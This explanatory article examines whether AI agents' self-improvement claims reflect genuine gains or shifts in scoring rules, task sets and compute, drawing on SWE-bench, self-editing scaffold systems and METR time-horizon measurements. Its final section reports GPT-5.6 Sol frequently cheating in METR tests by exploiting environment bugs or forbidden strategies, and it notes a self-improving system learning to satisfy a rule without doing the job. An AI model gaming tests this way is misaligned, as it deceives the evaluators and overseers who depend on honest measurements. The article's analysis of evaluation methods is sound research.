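# Real and apparent self-improvement in AI agents: how scoring rules, task sets and compute raise benchmark scores

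## What a claim of self-improvement measures

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence occurs when a system changes itself and then performs better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the idea from I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined machines that design more capable machines, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine of 2003. The Gödel Machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward.

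Present-day systems make a change without proving that it will help, run some tests, and keep the change if the score went up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that systems with little else in common share this step, whether they edit instructions, memories, tools or whole programs. The evidence that a system improved itself is therefore usually a higher score, which can have several causes.

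Most of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, one word or piece of a word at a time. What it learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed unless somebody trains it further. It usually picks each word or piece partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

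A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is code that gives it instructions, connects it to tools such as a file search or a command line, stores notes, and calls it repeatedly until the job ends. Some sources call this a harness. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which Ren and colleagues write as (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a scoring rule, which turns the agent's output on each task into a number.

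### One repair task, from prompt to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 software repairs selected from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects. Each selected change had resolved a reported problem and made at least one failing test pass. SWE-bench Verified is a later subset of 500 tasks that people checked by hand.

One of those 500, django-11099, comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Django checks each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The dollar sign marks the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z` in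 both places the pattern occurs.

The agent receives this report and a copy of Django from before the repair. It must return a patch, a file listing the lines to change. It does not see the tests used to evaluate the patch (*Kozuchi Agent*, 2026).

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) describes how two agents approached the task. System A began by searching a directory that did not exist relative to its working directory. It then found the file, changed both patterns as Grosse had suggested, and wrote two test scripts that crashed because Django's settings were missing. A third script ran and confirmed that the new patterns reject a trailing line break, and the agent then submitted its change. Its log is almost 99,000 characters long, for a change of two lines. System B made the same two edits. It first compared the old pattern with the new one, then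 ran Django's existing authentication tests, all 494 of which passed.

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official scoring rule. The evaluation service applies the agent's patch and the developers' own test changes to the old copy of the project, then runs the tests. The task counts as 1 if all the tests that failed before the repair now pass and all those that passed before still pass. Otherwise it counts as 0.

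The patch does not have to match the developers' repair. The developer who finished the Django fix noticed that `^` and `\A` behave alike here, kept `^`, and changed only the end of the pattern, and the line still reads that way in Django 4.2. The tests in Django's *test_validators.py* now give both validators a name that ends in a line break and check for an error. Either version of the pattern produces that error, so both agents' patches should pass, and if they do, both agents get a 1. The score does not reflect System B's more careful checking or the three stray files that System A left behind.

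An agent that repaired only one of the two validators would score 0 under the official rule and 0.5 under a rule that gave credit for each repaired validator. The official rule can also give too much credit. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows a patch for another project that is wrong but passes the tests, because the tests do not cover everything a patch can affect.

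The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. In Johnson and Helm's notation, an agent f has the score

y(f) = (1/M) × Σ E[s(f(t))],

where M is the number of tasks, the sum runs over the tasks t, s is the scoring rule with its 0 or 1, and E is the average over the agent's own randomness. With 500 tasks, the username repair is worth 0.2 percentage points.

### Four things called self-improvement

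At least four different arrangements go by the name.

An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, meaning its prompts, tools and control code, without changing the model's weights. It proposes edits, scores each edited version on a set of tasks, and keeps a version that does better. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known system of this kind. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests edits on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof that they help. The scaffold can have a large effect on scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Johnson and Helm list the model Claude Opus 4.6 at 66% in a scaffold called Mux and at 81.8% in one called Forge, though the two may also have used different amounts of compute.

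A model can also train on its own answers. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this that works one question at a time. The system measures the model's confidence in each possible action. If the top two are close, the model writes one new example resembling the question, trains briefly on it, answers, and then returns to its original weights. Accuracy rose by 4.26 to 6.05 percentage points across four tool-use benchmarks, with an average gain of 5.48. The usual explanation for how a model can improve without new information is sharpening, in which training makes the model produce more reliably what it could already produce sometimes.

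In a third arrangement, the weights and code stay fixed, and the agent carries notes from one task to the next. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) tests this in the video game Outer Wilds, where the world resets every 22 minutes and only the player's knowledge survives. The agent answers 164 questions about the game world after each round. Yu and Tian also check whether its recorded play supports its answers, because the model may have known the right answer before it played. Ren and colleagues would reasonably count memory as part of the scaffold, but unlike the rest of the scaffold, memory makes the order of the tasks matter.

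Memory does not always help, and counting the tasks that improved can give a different result from averaging the change in score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares agents with and without experience from earlier work on the same task. For the model Kimi, experience raised the score on 17 of 32 tasks and lowered it on 10, but the average change was slightly below zero, so the losses must have been larger on average than the gains.

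The fourth arrangement is a whole laboratory whose models help its staff build the next models. This is the closest to what Good had in mind and the hardest to measure, because what improves is a combination of people, models and computers that nobody can run twice on the same 500 tasks. The claim is also usually that the laboratory gets faster at making progress, which is different from having a better product. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes this distinction for robots. Showing that an improvement procedure has itself become better would require starting the old and new procedures from the same learner, with the same resources, and comparing how much each gains.

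### The score as a function

For all of these except perhaps the laboratory, it helps to write the score as a function of four things:

S(agent, scoring rule, tasks, compute).

Compute here means all the processing the agent uses on the tasks: the number of attempts, the length of its reasoning and the calls to the model. Johnson and Helm's formula has no separate term for compute, because they treat the whole running system as f. Compute should still be considered separately here, because the same agent can score higher just by trying three times.

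A claim of self-improvement says that the change in the agent caused the rise. Call the agent before the change A₀ and the agent after it A₁. The claim is then that

S(A₁, R, T, C) > S(A₀, R, T, C),

with the same scoring rule R, the same tasks T and the same compute C on both sides. An alternative explanation says that R, T or C changed along the way and did some or all of the work. There is also chance. S is an average over the agent's randomness, and a real evaluation gives only an estimate of it, often from few tasks. In Johnson and Helm's data for SWE-bench Verified, a score from 20 randomly chosen tasks misses the agent's full score by about 8 points on average, and a score from 5 tasks misses it by more than 17.

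Published scores often differ in several ways at once. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues' best result on SWE-bench using an ordinary text search to find the relevant files was 1.96%, from Claude 2. The highest SWE-bench Verified score in Johnson and Helm's list is 79.2%, from December 2025. Better models surely account for most of that rise, but the task set also shrank from 2,294 tasks to 500 selected ones, and an agent that searches, edits and tests in a loop uses far more compute than a model that writes one patch from a fixed prompt. The two scores alone are not enough to work out how much each change contributed.

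Even a change to the agent can be hard to distinguish from extra compute. The method of Acikgoz and colleagues resets the model's weights to their starting values after every question, so the model is unchanged at the end of the benchmark. Ren and colleagues cite the result as evidence for self-improving agents, although their own formal definition requires lasting changes. One can describe the method as a new agent with a better procedure, or as the old model with extra work on the questions it finds hard. Giving the original model the same extra compute on those questions would show how much of the 5.48-point gain depends on the training.

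Readers of a paper cannot always tell what its experiment held fixed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) applies a checklist to published self-improvement claims, with items for evaluation on tasks not used for the improvement, a comparison at equal budget, and a control in which nothing improved. The raters agreed 97% of the time on which domain a paper belonged to, but 60% of the time, not very far above chance, on whether it contained a comparison at equal budget.

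### One attempt or several

The simplest way to spend more compute is to try again. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.4 and three attempts, this gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks on the first attempt would solve 78% of them within three attempts, without having improved.

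An agent that finds a correct answer in one of three attempts still has to choose that answer to submit. Best-of-N means making N attempts and using a checker or a ranking to choose which one to submit. Its score equals pass@N with a perfect checker and pass@1 with a random choice, and real checkers give scores somewhere in between.

In Johnson and Helm's list, Skywork-SWE-32B scores 38% on SWE-bench Verified. A second entry for the system, labelled "TTS_Bo8", which presumably means best of eight, scores 47%. With p = 0.38 and k = 8, the formula gives 98%. An imperfect checker explains part of the gap between 47% and 98%. The rest arises because p varies between tasks and may be zero for some, in which case eight attempts are no better than one.

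Agents with the same average success rate can gain different amounts from extra attempts, depending on how their successes are spread across tasks. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task has a pass@1 of 40%, and so does an agent with an 80% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. With three attempts per task, the first agent's score rises to 78.4% and the second's to 49.6%. The second can never score above 50%, however many attempts it gets.

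### What "capability" can mean

People who argue over self-improvement often say that a system did or did not gain "new capability," a term that can mean at least three things.

Capability can mean what a model can solve at all, given many tries. Pass@k with a large k is the natural measure of this, and by that measure the even agent above is far more capable than the uneven one. But allowing many tries also rewards luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Guessing is much less likely to produce a correct patch to a large program.

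It can also mean what the model does reliably, which is closer to pass@1. Suppose that training lifts the even agent from a 40% chance on every task to 80%. Its pass@1 doubles, while its pass@16 goes from 99.97% to practically 100%. The training added almost nothing to the agent's reach, but it made the agent twice as good for someone who has to use the answers and can't check them.

Capability can also mean what the whole agent, model and scaffold together, gets done for a given amount of spending, such as ten dollars. By this definition, a better scaffold counts as a gain even though the model is unchanged, and a higher score that took five times the compute may not count as a gain.

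People in this debate differ partly in which of these meanings they use, so two people can accept the same numbers and still disagree about whether an agent improved. The choice of meaning should depend on the question being asked. If a laboratory wants to know how many experiments its agents can run in a month, cost is probably the relevant measure. Reach matters for someone who asks whether a model can go on training on its own answers indefinitely, because a model that only becomes more reliable at what it could already do will eventually stop improving.

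## The case that self-improving agents really improve

A coding agent can edit programs, including its own scaffold. If an edit makes the agent a better programmer, the agent should also make better edits the next time.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) state in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that their system depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher score on a coding benchmark is also better at improving its own code.

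### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

The starting agent is deliberately simple. It runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and has two tools. One runs shell commands. The other views and edits files, but it can only show or overwrite a whole file.

The system keeps an archive of every agent it has produced that can still edit code. In each round it picks a parent from the archive at random, and gives each agent the weight

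w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent at 20% gets about 0.05, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. After nine working children its weight has also fallen to 0.05. Weak agents always keep some chance, because a change that lowers the score now may make a later change possible.

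OpenAI's model o1 then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a bug report. The parent receives this report as a coding task and edits its own code, which produces a new agent. Because o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, information about the benchmark could leak into the edit. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that an agent had stored answers to particular tests.

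The system tests new agents in stages to save money. Each agent first tries 10 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code. The remaining agents try 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive then tries another 140, for a total of 200.

The agents do not edit the rule for picking parents, the design of the archive or the instructions to o1, all of which people wrote. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system so that agents can also edit the procedure that proposes the changes.

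### What the system gained and what it cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a 50-task subset and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money probably went to testing. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent on 60 tasks at $350, and 51.3% of the 80 new agents worked well enough to test, so the 60-task stage alone would have cost about $14,000.

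Six edits separate the starting agent from the winner:

- It rejects its own patch if the patch is empty or changes only test files, and tries again.
- It can view a chosen range of lines in a file.
- It can replace one exact piece of text, where before it had to rewrite the whole file.
- It summarises the earlier conversation when the log grows too long for the model.
- It writes up to three patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and picks one.
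- It reads its earlier patches and their test results before it writes the next.

A programmer would recognise the first four as sensible repairs. The last two also improve the procedure, but partly by using more compute on each task.

Zhang and colleagues looked up the score of OpenHands, a human-built scaffold, on the same 200 tasks with the same model. It had solved 51.0%. This supports the builders, since the self-improving system reached about the same score without anyone designing its tools. It also means that much of the 30-point gain came from catching up with what people already knew how to build.

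### Two runs with a part removed

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhang and colleagues reran it with one part switched off. In one version, the starting agent made all the edits, so the agents improved but the agent editing them did not. Another version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. They also tried a greedy version, which kept the archive but always picked the best agent as the parent.

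| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Testing dozens of agents and picking the best can add some points to a score by chance, but the run without an archive suggests that this effect is far too small to explain a gain of 30 points. That run also produced and tested many agents, and it gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot.

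The fixed improver tests a narrower claim, that an agent's improvements make it better at improving itself further. It reached 39.0%, so 19 of the 30 points came without any change to the agent that makes the edits, which leaves 11 points for the recursive part. Even if both scores come from 200 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives this difference a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the 11 points suggest a recursive effect but don't establish one. The Polyglot results add a little support. Three full runs there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the fixed improver's 28.0%.

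The comparison was also unequal in cost, since each of these two reduced runs cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full run. Only 32.5% of their new agents (26) could still edit code, against 51.3% (41) in the full run, so the full system had more candidates to choose from. The builders can fairly answer that a better improver should produce more working candidates. Still, these runs don't show how the fixed improver would have done with another $12,000.

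### Moving the finished agent elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished agents in new settings without editing them further. If an agent had only picked up quirks of its benchmark or its model, the gain should vanish when either changes.

| Agent developed on | New setting | Starting agent | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
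| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The third row is probably the best evidence in the study. An agent developed without any Polyglot exercises scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot. It's hard to see how memorised SWE-bench answers could have produced the first agent's score.

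In the first row, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in the starting scaffold than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it solved three times as many tasks in the finished scaffold as in the starting one. The starting scaffold seems to have held both models back, and the edits removed whatever was limiting them.

The last three rows are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues read the Polyglot results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but a gain of about one point is close to none. A scaffold can really improve one model's performance and barely help another's. Perhaps o3-mini had trouble with the starting tools and Claude did not. The finished scaffold raised o3-mini's score to 30.7%, a little below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with the starting scaffold.

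Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on only the Python exercises in Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did about as well on those languages as an agent developed on all of them.

Transfer of this kind makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the gain. It is much weaker evidence against extra compute as the explanation, because a scaffold that writes three patches and picks one will use that extra compute on any benchmark and with any model. The same tests decided success before and after the edits, so a change in the scoring rule did not produce the gain. However, an agent can also learn to satisfy a rule without doing the job, as this system did in a separate experiment on made-up answers.

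### A gain without a rise in spending

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) offers better evidence on compute. It uses a similar loop with a simpler rule for choosing the parent. The best agent so far reads the archive, decides on an improvement, and writes the next version.

"Best" here includes cost and speed. The utility of an agent is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

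where cost and time are per problem, any cost above $10 counts as $10, and an agent that runs out of time loses half its utility. Take an agent that spends $2 and 120 seconds on each problem. An edit that doubled both would lower U by 0.15, so it would have to raise the success rate by 30 percentage points just to break even. This makes it difficult to win by brute force.

On a fixed random set of 50 SWE-bench Verified questions, the score rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, for about $7,000. It rose unevenly, dropping from 44% after round 12 to 27% after round 13 before peaking at 53% after round 14.

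The highest score in such a series is partly luck, so averages are more reliable. The first four versions average 17.5% and the last seven about 45%, including the bad one. Between these two groups, the average cost per problem fell from $1.98 to $1.88, and the average time from 133 seconds to 116. The number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model reads and writes, hardly changed. So the agent more than doubled its average score while spending about the same.

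The costs are averages over four benchmarks, so spending on SWE-bench could have risen while spending on the others fell. The 53% was also measured on the same 50 questions that guided the search. Still, this result is the strongest early evidence that a scaffold can improve without simply running longer.

This agent also began with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and it soon wrote itself tools for smaller edits. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a name is defined in Python code, and its SWE-bench score rose from 27% to 47% in that round. Two teams' systems fixed similar limitations in similar ways, which makes it more believable that these fixes matter. It also suggests that some of the large early gains come from adding something obvious that the starting agent lacked.

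The self-improvement loop added little where the model already did well alone. Robeyns and colleagues ran a second experiment on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The starting agent averaged 76% across the two, and the edits added only marginal gains. o3-mini, the model that handled the agent's reasoning, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA by itself at its highest effort setting. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in the scaffold interrupted a model that could already reason well.

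### Choosing parents by their descendants

Both systems use an agent's own score to predict how good its offspring will be. The Darwin Gödel Machine's records give some reason to doubt this approach. Two ancestors of its best agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine was built in 2025 at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It counts the tasks that members of the clade have passed and failed. It then uses Thompson sampling to choose which clade to expand, drawing a random success rate for each clade from the range that fits its counts and picking the clade with the highest draw.

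Suppose one clade has passed 30 of 60 tasks and another 3 of 5. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the draws for the first clade will mostly lie between 38% and 62%, and those for the second between 22% and 88%. The second clade will therefore often have the higher draw, so the system will choose it and learn more about it. This lets the system keep testing a promising branch that has few results, while a branch that keeps failing is chosen less and less often.

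The builders also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could do what Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine does, within a given search budget. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) restates this theorem. It is a good reason to estimate clade values, but it assumes the system is given the exact values, while a real system has only a few dozen noisy test results.

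*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks (56.7%). The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 50.0%, but the two systems ran on different models and on task sets of different sizes, so the gap between their scores does not measure the value of the new selection rule.

*Evo²* (2026) compares self-improvement methods on one model, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine and its own method, which changes the model's weights together with its scaffold. Each method developed a scaffold on one coding benchmark, and the scaffold then ran unchanged on two others. *Evo²*'s own method did best in five of the six transfers. For example, its scaffold from SWE-bench Verified scored 72.4 on Polyglot. Gains from scaffold editing can evidently carry over to other benchmarks, but how well they carry over depends on the method.

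### Gains on tasks outside the search

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates two roles that the other systems combine. One model, the evolver, rewrites a scaffold, and another uses that scaffold to do the tasks. In the main experiments the second model is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a higher score can't come from a stronger model doing the tasks.

The scaffold starts with a tool for shell commands and a way to submit an answer. The evolver gets up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, and it sees results on 160 tasks in web research, office work and general assistance. The final scaffold then runs on 448 tasks that were not used in the search. This version counts even if an earlier one looked better, so a lucky score during the search does not become the result.

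All nine evolvers improved the starting scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, a gain of 16.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 16.1. The smallest gain was 6.2 points. A combination of scaffolds that people had built for each kind of task scored 47.5.

The gains are very uneven:

| Scaffold | Web research | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
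| By GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| By Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The overall scores match an equal average of the five benchmarks that supply the tasks, two of which test web research. On that weighting, web research accounts for about 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6 points. The model's main change for these tasks was to write tools for searching the web and fetching pages, which the starting scaffold lacked. This is a real improvement that holds up on unseen tasks, though it is also the first one a person would have made.

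Huang and colleagues put more emphasis on the general tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max scored 59.4 against the human-built scaffold's 56.3. That is a difference of only two tasks out of 64, and they ran each experiment once. On office work, no evolver gained more than 3.3 points, and two lost a little.

The choice of tasks also makes the gains look larger. A benchmark of scaffold editing needs tasks on which the scaffold matters, so Huang and colleagues tried 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 scaffolds. They removed 397 on which better scaffolds did no better, then favoured those on which better scaffolds helped most. An evolved scaffold would probably gain less on an ordinary mix of tasks. The 12 scaffolds came from runs by four models, and three of those models took the top three places on the final benchmark. They may simply be the strongest models, but the task selection could have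 helped them.

Progress tended to stall early. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average for its best score so far on the visible tasks, which suggests that it found good versions quickly. Huang and colleagues report that evolvers often damaged a good scaffold in later rounds. Most stopped before completing their 20 rounds because they proposed invalid code or repeated themselves. But Huang and colleagues also tested two evolvers with different budgets, and both did better with more time. The stalling therefore seems to be a weakness in how these models conduct a long search, and there may well be more improvements to find.

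To test other models, Huang and colleagues reran the whole search with a different model doing the tasks. With the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the overall score rose from 13.9 to 27.9 or 29.2, depending on the evolver. When GLM-5.2 rewrote a scaffold for itself, its score rose from 38.0 to 48.4, which is about as literal a case of self-improvement as the study contains. But when Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the scaffold for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.2's score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. These results show that models can improve scaffolds for several different models. They provide less evidence about whether a finished scaffold still helps when another model uses it, which is what the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests measured.

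### Controls the studies did and did not use

Three controls would best show whether a higher score comes from a better agent: a baseline with the same compute, repeated runs, and tests on tasks not used in the search.

| Study | Compute | Repeated runs | Tasks kept out of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Full run cost over twice as much as each of two reduced runs | Three, on Polyglot only | Yes, in the transfer tests |
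| Robeyns and colleagues | Cost per problem reported, and roughly flat | SWE-bench result from one 15-round run | No, the reported 50 questions also guided the search |
| Huang and colleagues | Same limits for every evolver, and costs reported for the evolver only | One run of each experiment | Yes, 448 tasks |

The most clearly missing baseline is an equal-budget one. Zhang and colleagues compare their finished agent with the results of weaker searches and with human-built scaffolds. The finished agent writes three patches and picks one, but the starting agent does not get to do this in any of these comparisons. Huang and colleagues cap each attempt at 300 steps and one hour, but a new scaffold can still use far more of that allowance than the one it replaced.

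Some newer studies include at least one of these controls. *HarnessCompass* (2026) develops a scaffold on 50 tasks and separately reports its score on 450 others. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) averages three runs, gives standard errors, and compares each method with an agent that does not evolve. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares scaffold editing with plain repeated attempts under the same compute budget. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain has not yet been tested this way.

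## The case that the scoring rule changed

Changing how successes are counted can raise or lower an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. The best-documented example comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR publishes its raw results and analysis code, so outsiders can apply a different scoring rule to the same runs and see how the scores change.

### How METR computes a time horizon

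METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this does not mean the model can work alone for two hours, and that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

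Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest take over 20 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no successful attempt to go by, a researcher estimates the length. Each model tries each task several times, and each try counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results, which is equivalent to

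p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12.0 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, which makes β about 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model completes 98% of one-minute tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so very little data constrains the far end of the curve.

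### The correction of March 2026

METR (2026) describes a mistake in its fitting procedure, which it fixed on 3 March. The procedure included a penalty that pushed β towards zero and so flattened every curve. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the model's horizon. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier language models less.

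The mistake therefore made recent progress look a little faster than it was. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a 20% cut equals five or six weeks of progress.

METR also found that under its rule a better model can get a lower score. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there have a large effect on the fit and flatten the whole curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, however, almost doubled, to over two hours.

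METR then tried other reasonable rules on the same runs:

| Rule applied to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published rule, after the fix | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Published rule, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Same slope and the adjustment | 7 h 51 min |

The rule with a common slope predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than any other rule METR tried, which is a fairly good reason to prefer 8 hours to 12. METR puts more weight on the width of its confidence interval. Metavert gives that interval as 5.3 to 60.6 hours, a range that contains every figure in the table. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is also very uncertain, because it extrapolates from the effect METR sees when it adds more error.

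The measured rate of progress also depends on whether the headline figure is the 50% or the 80% horizon. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12.0 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. Someone who needs an agent to succeed most of the time would have seen almost no progress. The intervals overlap so much that neither comparison is strong evidence on its own.

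### Whether the trend survives other rules

A scoring change that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people's times raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

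The doubling time itself could be wrong if more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested. The long tasks also have the weakest human data. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The models may well be ranked correctly, but equal ratios between horizons do not represent equal improvements, and a steady doubling time can hide this.

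METR's most basic choice is to use tasks that a program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program checks it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) moves further in this direction. This November update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful.

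In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses results like these to argue that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks and so overstates what models can do in real research. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's data and METR's trend differ in tasks as well as scoring, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the scoring rule.

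### One model with three horizons

The March correction was small beside what happened in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

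| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

At one doubling every four months, the difference between the first and last rows is worth more than 18 months of progress.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the four count as failures, 50% if the evaluator drops them and 70% if they count as successes. If the model had worked honestly on those four, it could have solved anywhere from none to all of them, so its honest success rate would be between 30% and 70%. Dropping the cheating runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but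 they may be the tasks it found hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which favours the lower end of the range.

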